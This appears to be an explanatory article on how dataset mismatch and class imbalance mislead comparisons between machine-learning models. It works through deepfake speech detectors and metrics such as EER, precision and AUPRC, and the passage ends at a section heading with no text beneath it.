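# How dataset differences and class imbalance mislead model comparisons, and how to check comparability first

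## What a comparison between models assumes about the data

Machine learning researchers compare models mainly by their scores on benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as one or more datasets and a metric that sums up a system's performance as one number. A dataset here is a collection of examples, each with an input (an image, a sentence, a patient's record) and the label that counts as the right answer. The score depends on the examples as well as the model, so attributing a difference in scores to the models assumes that both were tested on equally hard examples.

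Suppose that one team reports 90% accuracy for model A on dataset 1, and another team reports 84% for model B on dataset 2. A looks better by six points. Someone then runs both models on both datasets and gets these (invented) figures:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% |
| Model B | 93% | 84% |

B beats A by three points on dataset 1 and by four on dataset 2. A's six-point lead was the sum of two differences. A scores three points less than B on dataset 1, and B scores nine points more on dataset 1 than on dataset 2 (−3 + 9 = 6). Because the model and the dataset changed together, we can't separate their effects from the two published scores, a problem statisticians call confounding.

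*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1 for both datasets and σ is the logistic function, A's 90% puts its capability 2.20 units above the difficulty of dataset 1, and B's 84% puts its capability 1.66 units above the difficulty of dataset 2. A is then the more capable model only if dataset 2 is less than 0.54 units harder than dataset 1, and the two published scores don't determine that difference in difficulty. The other two cells of the table provide two estimates of it. A's fall from 90% to 80% implies that dataset 2 is 0.81 units harder, and B's fall from 93% to 84% implies 0.93. Both estimates exceed 0.54, so B is the more capable model under either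 one.

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They first dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because models with many results help put the benchmarks on a common scale. With enough overlap, one can compare two models that never ran on the same benchmark. This assumes that a single number captures a model's capability, which is only roughly true. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a multimodal one.

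### Different models on different datasets

The confound is familiar from medicine. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018) point out in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* that if the studies of test A enrolled different patients from the studies of test B, nobody can know whether a difference in accuracy comes from the tests or from the setting and the patients. In November 2017, 52 of the 88 diagnostic accuracy reviews in the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews, addressed a comparative question, but more than two thirds of the primary studies in those 52 reviews had looked at only one of the tests. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, cite a review by Takwoingi and colleagues in which studies that compared two tests directly gave different results from studies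 that did not. Only 31% of the available studies were direct comparisons.

Published AI models are often not tested on the same data or under the same setup. *Hearing Smarter*, a review of AI in hearing devices, covers 46 studies that used 78 datasets. Of the testing datasets, 46 were each used for only one model, and the review concludes that the studies' results could not be compared directly in quantitative terms. Language models have more benchmarks in common, but their developers report scores on different selections of them. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' own scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and found scores for 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found that 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models reran the rival models under one setup.

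If model A scores 90% on one dataset and model B scores 84% on another, the scores show how each model performed under its own conditions, but not which model is better. Running both models on both datasets removes this confound, because the two models' scores on each dataset then come from the same examples.

Two models can be tested on datasets with the same name but not on the same examples. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) discusses RelBench, a benchmark for models that make predictions from databases of linked tables. Some developers let their models see years of later records that RelBench's rules withhold. Under those rules, one such model lost over ten points of AUROC on two classification tasks. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, and guessing earns 50 points while a perfect ranking earns 100.) In another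 case, the benchmark's maintainers corrected a task, and the affected methods scored two to six points lower on the corrected version than in their original papers. Evaluation code can also change the result. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026), a study of methods for tracing faults in software systems, reports that two methods tested on the same cases switched order for two applications, depending on which input table the evaluation code read.

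### The same models, averaged over many datasets

Leaderboards usually run every model on every dataset and rank the models by their mean scores. This removes the confound of testing models on different datasets, but the mean still depends on which datasets are included. If model A beats model B by ten points on one dataset and loses by two points on each of four others, A's mean is 0.4 points higher even though B scores higher on four of the five datasets.

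Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases on ten public leaderboards by comparing up to 20 top models from each in pairs. Oh called a pair fragile if the model with the higher mean had a negligible lead relative to the variation between datasets, won on too few datasets, or would lose its lead if a fifth or fewer of the datasets were removed. The share of fragile pairs ranged from 39% on a language-model leaderboard to 75% on one for time-series forecasting. Oh grants that the thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a pair counts as fragile if it fails just one of the three tests. Still, a higher mean supports little beyond the claim that a model did best on average over this particular collection of datasets.

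A long list of datasets can also provide less evidence than it seems to. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on a method for creating synthetic examples of rare classes, found that many of the field's test datasets are splits of a few source datasets. Two splits of a source named yeast contain the same 51 examples of the rarer class and differ only in the examples that make up the other class, so a model that happens to suit those 51 examples gets credit twice.

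When datasets differ, the ranking of the models may differ too. Ockerman, Wu and Stewart (2022), in *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling*, trained four image networks on each of eight datasets. The networks ranked in the same order of accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, which are standard benchmarks of everyday images, but in a different order on all four farming datasets.

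### One model, trained on one dataset and tested on another

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia who were held out of training, and for 61% of people in Maryland. Both figures come from the same model, so the nine-point drop cannot come from a difference in model design and instead measures the effect of moving this model from one state to the other. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a single dataset into training and test parts, would not have revealed the drop, because every part would have come from West Virginia.

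The nine-point drop does not show how much another model would lose, or why this one did. Testing every model on every dataset would show how much the others lose, but explaining the drop requires examining how the two datasets differ.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A classification dataset pairs each input x with a label y. The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) gives the share of each class, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers used several names for the same mismatch between datasets and one name for several mismatches, and proposed formal definitions. They wrote the definitions for training and test data, but they apply to any two datasets.

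A mismatch in inputs, or covariate shift, is a difference in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Such a mismatch can change a model's score substantially even if its error rate on each kind of image stays the same. If a model errs on 10% of day images and 30% of night images, its error rate is 14% on a dataset with four day images to every night image, and 26% if the proportions are reversed.

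In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class balance p(y) differs between datasets, but the distribution of examples within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, pneumonia may look the same on X-rays from a hospital ward and a screening programme, but a far larger share of the ward's patients will have it.

In concept shift, the labelling rule differs between datasets, so p(y|x) differs while p(x) stays the same. For example, two teams may label the same online comments for abuse, but only one counts sarcasm as abuse.

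A difference in class balance can easily look like a difference in the labelling rule, because both change p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with one feature and two classes, whose values form bell curves of equal width centred at −1.5 and 1.5. With equal shares of the classes, an input at 0, halfway between the curves, belongs to the upper class with probability 0.5. If the upper class makes up 80% of the data, the probability for the same input is 0.8, even though no example has been relabelled. It therefore helps to test p(y) and p(x|y) as well. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides a method, DetectShift, that tests each of these distributions separately and makes the results comparable.

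Real datasets tend to differ in several ways at once, so Cai and colleagues split a drop in performance into parts. They define a shared population, made up of the kinds of input that are common in both datasets, and estimate the model's average error four times: on the first dataset, on the shared population with the first dataset's labels, on the shared population with the second dataset's labels, and on the second dataset. The difference between the two middle estimates measures the effect of the change in p(y|x), since the inputs stay fixed. The differences between the first two estimates and between the last two measure the effect of changes in p(x).

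For West Virginia and Maryland, the method attributed much of the drop to a change in p(y|x). Cai and colleagues had deliberately created this change by leaving education out of the data. Marylanders have more education on average, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education reached 70% accuracy in Maryland. In a companion experiment, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the method correctly attributed the drop to a change in the inputs. Adding data on older people raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

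### Class imbalance and the confusion matrix

A dataset has class imbalance when its classes have unequal shares of the examples. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the larger class divided by the number in the smaller. This ratio depends partly on how someone splits the data. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, it ranges from 2.5 to 41.4 across 14 splits of the yeast source.

A confusion matrix for a two-class task counts the four possible outcomes. The figures below are calculated from results that *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reports for an AI system in a study by Berg and colleagues. The imbalance ratio is 702 to 56, or 12.5.

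| | Flagged as positive | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 56 positive cases | 53 | 3 |
| 702 negative cases | 148 | 554 |

The true positive rate, also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of positives that the system flags, here 53 of 56, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, 148 of 702, or 21%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, 53 of 201, or 26%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, which is 80%. A system that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 93%.

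Each of the two rates is calculated from a single row of the matrix. Precision and accuracy use both rows, so they change with prevalence, the share of positives in the data. In another study from the same review, by Cao and colleagues, the AI system had a false positive rate of only 5%, but its precision was almost the same, at 26%, because negatives outnumbered positives by 48 to 1.

### Embeddings

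Researchers can compare class balance by counting labels, but to compare images or texts they need a measure of similarity, so they use embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a trained network assigns to an input, and similar inputs tend to have vectors that lie close together. Lin and Lin turned written descriptions of benchmarks into vectors with the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and treated a small angle between two vectors as a sign of related content. Cai and colleagues used the output of a classifier's second-to-last layer as the embedding of a satellite image.

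In both cases the network computes the embedding from the input alone, so closeness between embeddings is evidence about p(x), and two datasets with near-identical embeddings can still follow different labelling rules. Cai and colleagues found a related problem with DANN, a method that trains a network to produce embeddings that do not reveal which dataset an image came from. DANN reduced the loss of accuracy due to differing inputs, but the loss due to a changed relation between embedding and label grew, and DANN did no better than ordinary training on the newer images.

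### What a comparability check asks

Before anyone ranks models across two datasets, they should check whether the same model would score about the same on both, because a difference between those scores would not come from the model's design. The datasets in the worked table fail this check because A's score drops ten points from one to the other and B's drops nine.

Scores alone are a poor guide to whether two datasets are comparable, even though running a few models on both is the direct way to check. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Metric Hub* that performance depends jointly on the data, the architecture and the training procedure. They conclude that medical datasets need checks that do not depend on any model, including checks of class balance and of drift between distributions.

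Similar average scores on two datasets also don't show that the datasets will rank models the same way. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes two datasets for extracting topics from texts, with mean scores of 0.536 and 0.547. GPT-4o Mini ranked 18th on one and 2nd on the other, while Llama 3.1 8B ranked 2nd and 14th. Chance probably explains some of these differences because many of the models had very close scores, but two datasets are too few to tell how much.

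## How class balance changes the scores of speech deepfake detectors

A speech deepfake is a recording in which software imitates a human voice, either by reading text aloud or by converting one person's speech into another's voice. Detectors give each recording a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Fake speech is the positive class here, so true positives are flagged fakes and false positives are flagged real recordings.

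### A test set that is 97% fake

Fakes are probably rare among the recordings a detector judges in practice, but they are the majority in most datasets that researchers use to test detectors. Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed 45 datasets of fake speech, images and video and compared them with 15 datasets for detecting network intrusions, an older problem that also involves finding rare attacks. Attacks made up at most half of the test data in 13 of the 15 intrusion datasets, whereas fakes made up at least half in 32 of the 45 deepfake datasets. The speech datasets were the most lopsided, at about 88% fake.

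ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech, produced the most cited public dataset of deepfake speech in the survey. About 97% of the test recordings in its 2021 deepfake task are fake, so a program that flagged every recording as fake would be about 97% accurate. Such imbalance arises easily because developers can make many fakes from one real recording.

However, accuracy is rarely the main score in this field. About 90% of the speech datasets in the survey use the equal error rate (EER), and about half use nothing else. Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer real recordings but miss more fakes. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged equals the share of fakes missed. Each share is calculated from only one class, so doubling the number of fakes doesn't change the EER if the added fakes resemble the existing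 ones. But the EER describes a single threshold, which may be far from the detector's default.

Layton and colleagues retrained five detectors on the ASVspoof data and measured their true and false positive rates at the default threshold, a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | EER | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQCC-GMM | 25.4% | 44.9% | 13.1% |
| LFCC-GMM | 25.5% | 44.2% | 8.8% |
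| LFCC-LCNN | 22.9% | 94.7% | 41.7% |
| RawNet2 | 22.1% | 95.9% | 36.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 4.1% | 99.9% | 26.9% |

LFCC-GMM is a simple statistical model of hand-designed sound features. LFCC-LCNN feeds the same kind of features to a neural network. Their EERs differ by less than three percentage points, but at the default threshold LFCC-LCNN catches more than twice as many fakes and wrongly flags nearly five times as many real recordings. The wav2vec detector, which builds on a large network pretrained on speech, has by far the lowest EER, although its EER in the retraining was higher than the 2.85% its developers reported.

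The study's best-known result is an estimate for a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month. If 1 call in 1,074 is a deepfake, the centre receives about four deepfakes a month. The wav2vec detector would catch all four and also flag 1,182 real calls. LFCC-GMM would catch two and flag 387 real calls, according to Layton and colleagues' conference slides. (The paper gives 38, which does not fit its own false positive rate.) About one in 290 of the wav2vec detector's alarms would be a deepfake (the paper rounds this to 1 in 333), compared with about one in 215 for LFCC-GMM. The figure of 1 in 1,074 comes from benchmarks of call-centre fraud, because the survey found no study of how common deepfakes are.

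### Class balance in newer datasets

Class balance varies among later datasets. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of English-language datasets, and *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) gives those for the latest ASVspoof challenge. The shares below are calculated from these counts.

| Dataset | Real | Fake | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
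| ASVspoof 2019, logical access task | 12,483 | 108,978 | 90% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 22,617 | 589,212 | 96% |
| In-the-Wild (2022) | 19,963 | 11,816 | 37% |
| LibriSeVoc (2023) | 13,201 | 79,206 | 86% |
| MLAAD (2024) | none | 76,000 | 100% |
| ASVspoof 5, Track 1 test set (2024) | 138,688 | 542,086 | 80% |

A program that labels every recording fake would have 96% accuracy on the ASVspoof 2021 task and 37% on In-the-Wild. It would score 100% on MLAAD, which has no real recordings and so can measure only the true positive rate. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a simple classifier on the English part of a later version of MLAAD. It caught an average of 89% of fakes across 84 speech generators, and 39% for the hardest one. These figures show which generators are hard to detect, but a detector could improve all of them by flagging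 more recordings.

Video and image test sets have the same problem. The video test sets used in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) range from 11% to 98% fake. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of image detectors, 79% of the images are fake, so a detector that calls every image fake gets an accuracy of 79% and an F1 score of 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall).

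### How the ranking changes with prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, here the share of recordings that are fake. A detector is right about a fraction TPR of the fakes and a fraction 1 − FPR of the real recordings, so its accuracy is

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Precision follows from the same two rates. Out of N recordings, the detector flags πN × TPR fakes and (1 − π)N × FPR real recordings. Dividing the flagged fakes by everything flagged gives

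precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate a detector's precision, the share of flagged recordings that are fake, which Layton and colleagues call the Bayesian detection rate. Among 10,000 recordings of which 1% are fake, LFCC-GMM would flag 44 of the 100 fakes and 871 of the 9,900 real recordings, for a precision of 4.8%. The wav2vec detector would flag nearly all 100 fakes but also 2,663 real recordings, for a precision of 3.6%.

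The next table applies both formulas to the measured rates of the two detectors.

| Share of fakes | LFCC-GMM accuracy | wav2vec accuracy | LFCC-GMM precision | wav2vec precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 45.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 67.7% | 86.5% | 83.4% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 86.5% | 75.8% | 35.8% | 29.2% |
| 1% | 90.7% | 73.4% | 4.8% | 3.6% |

The wav2vec detector leads by more than 50 points of accuracy on the ASVspoof test set, but with the same two detectors it trails by 17 points when only 1% of the recordings are fake. It is 55.7 points more accurate on fakes (99.9 − 44.2) and 18.1 points less accurate on real recordings (26.9 − 8.8), so which detector scores higher depends on the share of fakes, π. Their accuracies are equal when 55.7π = 18.1(1 − π), which gives π = 24.5%. At 1% fakes, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, higher than either detector.

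Precision does not reverse. Written as odds, the formula becomes

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

The ratio TPR/FPR is 5.0 for LFCC-GMM and 3.7 for the wav2vec detector, so LFCC-GMM has the higher precision at every prevalence. When 97% of the samples are fake, both precisions are so close to 100% that they barely differ.

The odds formula also shows why the false positive rate matters so much when fakes are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, and 8.3% if 0.1% are. At the lower attack rate, restoring precision to about 47% would require cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% would lift precision only to about 9%.

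The ranking of image detectors can change in a similar way. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector with an ensemble of several detectors. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times the single detector's. At a prevalence of 1%, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%, which reverses the practical reading of the study's main results.

### What a different threshold would do

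The reversal between LFCC-GMM and the wav2vec detector holds at the default threshold of 0.5. Layton and colleagues convert both detectors' raw scores to a range from 0 to 1 using a function that maps a raw score of zero to 0.5, but zero isn't necessarily a sensible cut-off for either detector.

The wav2vec detector's EER of 4.1% means that at some other threshold it has a false positive rate of 4.1% and a true positive rate of 95.9%, both better than LFCC-GMM's 8.8% and 44.2%. At that threshold it would have higher accuracy and precision than LFCC-GMM at every prevalence. With 1% fakes, its accuracy would be 96% and its precision 19%. The call centre would get about 180 false alarms a month instead of 1,182, and would still catch nearly all the deepfakes. The example therefore shows that the ranking of two detectors at fixed thresholds can change with prevalence, not that LFCC-GMM is better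 at separating fake from real speech.

Layton and colleagues raised RawNet2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which cut its false positive rate from 36.2% to 0.99% and its true positive rate from 95.9% to 53%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the higher threshold raises precision from about 0.3% to about 5%.

The default-threshold figures still matter to a user who cannot choose a better threshold. Finding the EER threshold requires labelled test data, and a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. Pham and colleagues trained the same model on two collections of speech, one with many speech generators and one with many real speakers, and tested both versions on In-the-Wild. The EER threshold corresponded to a fake probability of about 0.96 for the first version and about 0.03 for the second. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first version's errors were mostly on real speech and the second's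 were mostly on fakes. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio detectors, uses accuracy at one fixed threshold because computing EER separately on each dataset gives the detector a new threshold every time.

Choosing the threshold on the wrong data can greatly increase a detector's errors. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested image detectors on real smartphone photos. The detector UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the photos when its threshold was set on images from an old generator, and 39.1% when the threshold was set by the same rule on modern images.

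Calibration can reduce this problem. It adjusts a detector's scores so that they measure how much more likely a recording is under one class than under the other. The user can then set a threshold using the expected prevalence and how serious each kind of mistake is. *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for fake-audio detection, calibrated a detector on the ASVspoof 5 development data. On the test data, a weighted measure of the detector's errors at a preset threshold fell from 0.417 to 0.224. On the development data, it fell to 0.047. Some of the gap arises because the test set contains different attacks that are harder to detect.

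ASVspoof 5 replaced the EER as its main score with a detection cost. Wang and colleagues assume that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a real recording. Up to a constant factor, the expected cost is then

cost = 1.9 × FPR + (1 − TPR),

where 1.9 is (1/10) × (0.95/0.05). The 80% share of fakes in the test set does not enter the formula. At their default thresholds, LFCC-GMM would have a cost of 0.73 and the wav2vec detector 0.51, so the wav2vec detector wins, even though its accuracy at 5% fakes is only 74% against LFCC-GMM's 89%. Accuracy treats a missed fake and a false alarm as equally bad. In the call centre, the wav2vec detector catches two more deepfakes at the price of 795 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed deepfake costs more than about 400 unnecessary checks.

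The ASVspoof 5 challenge ranks systems by the lowest detection cost they could reach at any threshold, which assumes that someone finds the best threshold. This ranking can differ from a ranking by equal error rate (EER). In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), the model with the lowest detection cost on ASVspoof 5 was outside the top ten by EER.

### Separating class balance from content

Layton and colleagues also tested whether imbalance in the training data biases a detector. About 90% of the ASVspoof training recordings are fake. They added real speech until fakes made up 75%, 50% and then 25% of the data, retraining the detectors each time. On the original test set, which is 97% fake, the detectors performed worse as the share of real training speech rose. On a new test set of nearly 150,000 real recordings, false positives became rarer, with RawNet2's rate dropping from 54.4% to 0.09%.

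A change in balance alone could cause some of this. Going from nine fakes per real recording to one fake per three real recordings divides the odds that a training example is fake by 27. If the examples within each class stayed the same, an ideal detector's odds for every recording would also be divided by 27. A recording that scored 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) would then score 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3). Fewer recordings of either class would pass the fixed threshold of 0.5, so both true and false positives would fall, as they did in the experiment. The order of the scores, and therefore the EER, would stay the same.

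But the examples within each class also changed. The added speech came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, while the real speech in earlier ASVspoof challenges came from about 100 speakers in an echo-free room. Layton and colleagues matched the added recordings to the originals in length, number of speakers, recordings per speaker and ratio of women to men, but the recordings still differed in microphones, rooms and speaking style. Part of the all-real test set also came from LibriSpeech. A detector could have learned to classify audiobook recordings as real, which would lower its false positive rate on that test set whatever the class balance.

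The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of more real speech and different real speech. One way to separate the two would be to give the real recordings more weight in the same training set, which changes the effective balance but not the content. Another would be to replace some of the original real speech with LibriSpeech while keeping the number of real recordings constant.

Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, paired fakes from 164 speech synthesizers with nine kinds of real speech and computed a separate EER for each pair. One detector's average EER was 1% when the real speech was news text read aloud and 22% when it was celebrity interviews. The fakes were the same in both cases, and the EER does not depend on the ratio of fake to real recordings, so the difference comes from the real speech.

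The mixture of recordings within a class also affects the EER. In one example, Kwok and colleagues found an EER threshold of −3.78 for subsets A and B together, and 1.95 for A and C. With all three in one test set, the threshold was −3.67, but it moved towards 1.95 when they kept only a tenth or a hundredth of B. A synthesizer with many recordings can therefore largely determine the threshold for a whole test set, while a dangerous one with few recordings may hardly affect the score.

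*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 detectors on 14 datasets. One detector, AASIST, had an EER of 0.8% on ASVspoof 2019, the dataset it was trained on, but 43% on In-the-Wild, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The paper also reports a pooled EER, calculated by applying one threshold to the recordings from all datasets together. XLSR-Mamba ranked second among the open-source detectors by average EER over the datasets, at 14.2%, but fifth by pooled EER, at 20.1%.

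Commercial detectors have since become much better on these datasets. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that, on the same leaderboard, its own system is 98.5% accurate and Modulate's VELMA-2 is 98.4% accurate when all recordings count equally. When all datasets count equally, VELMA-2 leads by 98.9% to 98.8%. A system with such high accuracy can still have a substantial false positive rate. Teffic-Audio's accuracy on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task is 99.7%, but real speech makes up less than 4% of that dataset. If all the errors were on real speech, the system would flag about 7% of the real recordings as fake.

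### AUROC and AUPRC

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by summarising a detector's performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUROC is the area under it. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the true positive rate), and AUPRC is the area under that curve.

Changing the proportion of positive examples changes a detector's precision-recall curve but not its ROC curve, as long as the mix of examples within each class stays the same. At a threshold where a detector has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, its precision is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89 if half of the examples are positive, but 0.040/(0.040 + 0.095) = 0.30 if 5% are. Precision also falls at other thresholds, by different amounts.

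McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both areas in terms of false positive rates. Take the score of each positive example in turn as the threshold t. Let FPR(t) be the share of negatives that score above t, and F(t) the share of all examples that do. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)],

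where both averages run over the positive examples. The first formula gives the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. In the second, (1 − π) × FPR(t)/F(t) is the share of false alarms among the flagged examples, or 1 minus precision, so AUPRC is an average precision.

If a detector guesses, its scores are unrelated to the labels, so at every threshold it flags the same share of negatives as of all examples. FPR(t)/F(t) is therefore 1, and the formulas give an AUPRC of 1 − (1 − π) = π. On the ASVspoof 2021 test set, a guessing detector has an AUPRC of 0.97 if fakes are the positive class and 0.03 if real speech is. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Layton and colleagues warn against simply applying AUPRC to fakes in such a dataset because a guessing detector scores only 0.03 below a perfect one.

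Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false alarms among the highest scores, where F(t) is small. Suppose a test set has two positives and eight negatives. Detector X ranks the positives 1st and 6th, and detector Y ranks them 3rd and 4th. For X, no negatives score above the first positive and four score above the second, so the average false positive rate is 25%. For Y, two negatives score above each positive, which also gives 25%, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75. But the average of the precision at each positive is (1/1 + 2/6)/2 = 0.67 for X and (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42 for Y.

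Replacing each of the eight negatives with ten similar ones lowers prevalence from 20% to 2.4%. Both AUROCs remain at 0.75, but average precision falls to 0.52 for X and 0.07 for Y.

Which detector is better depends on the task. If an investigator has time to check only one recording, X is better because it ranks a fake first. If the investigator must find both fakes in the original test set, Y is better because finding them takes four checks with Y and six with X.

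Many researchers recommend AUPRC when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that AUROC can mislead here because even many false alarms are a small share of the negatives when negatives are so numerous. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying imbalanced data, also recommends AUPRC, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015). This concern is sound when precision matters. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 1% looks small on a ROC curve but means about ten false alarms for every positive example.

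McDermott and colleagues reject the general recommendation. They define a mistake as a negative ranked just above a positive, and prove that correcting one raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it occurs but raises AUPRC more when it occurs among high scores. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter for the task, which class imbalance does not determine. They also searched over 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model, and report that researchers often claim AUPRC is superior without a citation or cite papers that do not argue it.

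They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher prevalence. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of people were positive, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group, and in one version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and agreed with the theory where prevalence differed more.

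The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about the purpose of the score. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, notes from earlier work that AUROC and AUPRC can rank two detectors differently only when their ROC curves cross. Beam also used simulations to compare how well each measure distinguishes detectors of similar quality, given the random variation in a finite test set. AUROC was generally better, but AUPRC was better for choosing among strong classifiers when positives were rare. That exception may well apply to modern deepfake detectors.

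AUROC is clearly better than AUPRC for comparisons across datasets because a difference in prevalence alone does not change it. An AUPRC of 0.6 is far better than guessing on a dataset with 1% positives, but far worse than guessing on the ASVspoof 2021 test set if fakes are the positives. Some researchers divide AUPRC by prevalence to correct for this. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) calls the result an enrichment ratio, which is 1 for guessing at any prevalence. But a perfect classifier has a ratio of 100 at 1% prevalence and 2 at 50%, so the ratio does not put datasets on a common scale either.

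### What to report

To undo the effect of class balance, a reader needs at least the number of examples in each class and the true and false positive rates at a stated threshold. The reader can then calculate accuracy and precision for a different proportion of deepfakes. Layton and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the raw scores so that others can compute these rates at any threshold.

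Researchers can compare detectors fairly at a single operating point by setting each one's threshold so that all have the same false positive rate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because flagging authentic media as fake is harmful. Speech researchers sometimes fix the rate of missed fakes instead. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) sets the threshold so that 1% of fakes pass, then reports how much real speech the detector rejects. This measure is called "FRR @ 1% FAR", where FAR is the rate of accepting fakes as real, though it is easy to misread as the false positive rate.

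Recomputing results at a common prevalence can change a comparison. The medical imaging systems in the studies by Berg and by Cao both had a precision of 26%, but at imbalance ratios of 12.5 and 48. Multiplying the odds of that precision by each ratio gives a TPR/FPR of about 4.5 for Berg's system and 17 for Cao's. If 10% of patients were positive in both studies, the precisions would be about 33% and 65%. This is a large difference between systems with the same published precision, although the studies' patients may have differed in other ways too.

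The same correction works for AUPRC if the raw scores are available. One puts the true and false positive rates at every threshold into the precision formula with the chosen prevalence, then calculates the area under the new curve. If the prevalence in real use is unknown, testing a range of values is more informative than guessing one. Layton and colleagues suggest adding values ten times higher and lower than the expected prevalence, and they use eight values from 0.01% to 90% for deepfakes.

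When fakes are rare, a small error in the measured false positive rate causes a large error in estimated precision. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and flags 10 of 1,000 real recordings. Its measured false positive rate is 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If 1% of recordings are fake, precision would be 57% at a false positive rate of 0.7% and 41% at a rate of 1.3%. A test set that is 97% fake needs over 33,000 recordings to include 1,000 real ones.

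All these corrections assume that the true and false positive rates stay the same when prevalence changes. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) says that these rates carry over from one pool of data to another but precision does not. That is correct if the pools differ only in class balance, but speech datasets usually differ in content too. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reports that a detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59% of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019 as real, a true positive rate of only 41%. Recomputing its ASVspoof 5 results at the prevalence of ASVspoof 2019 would therefore not have predicted its score there.

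## What stratified cross-validation misses in leukaemia cell images

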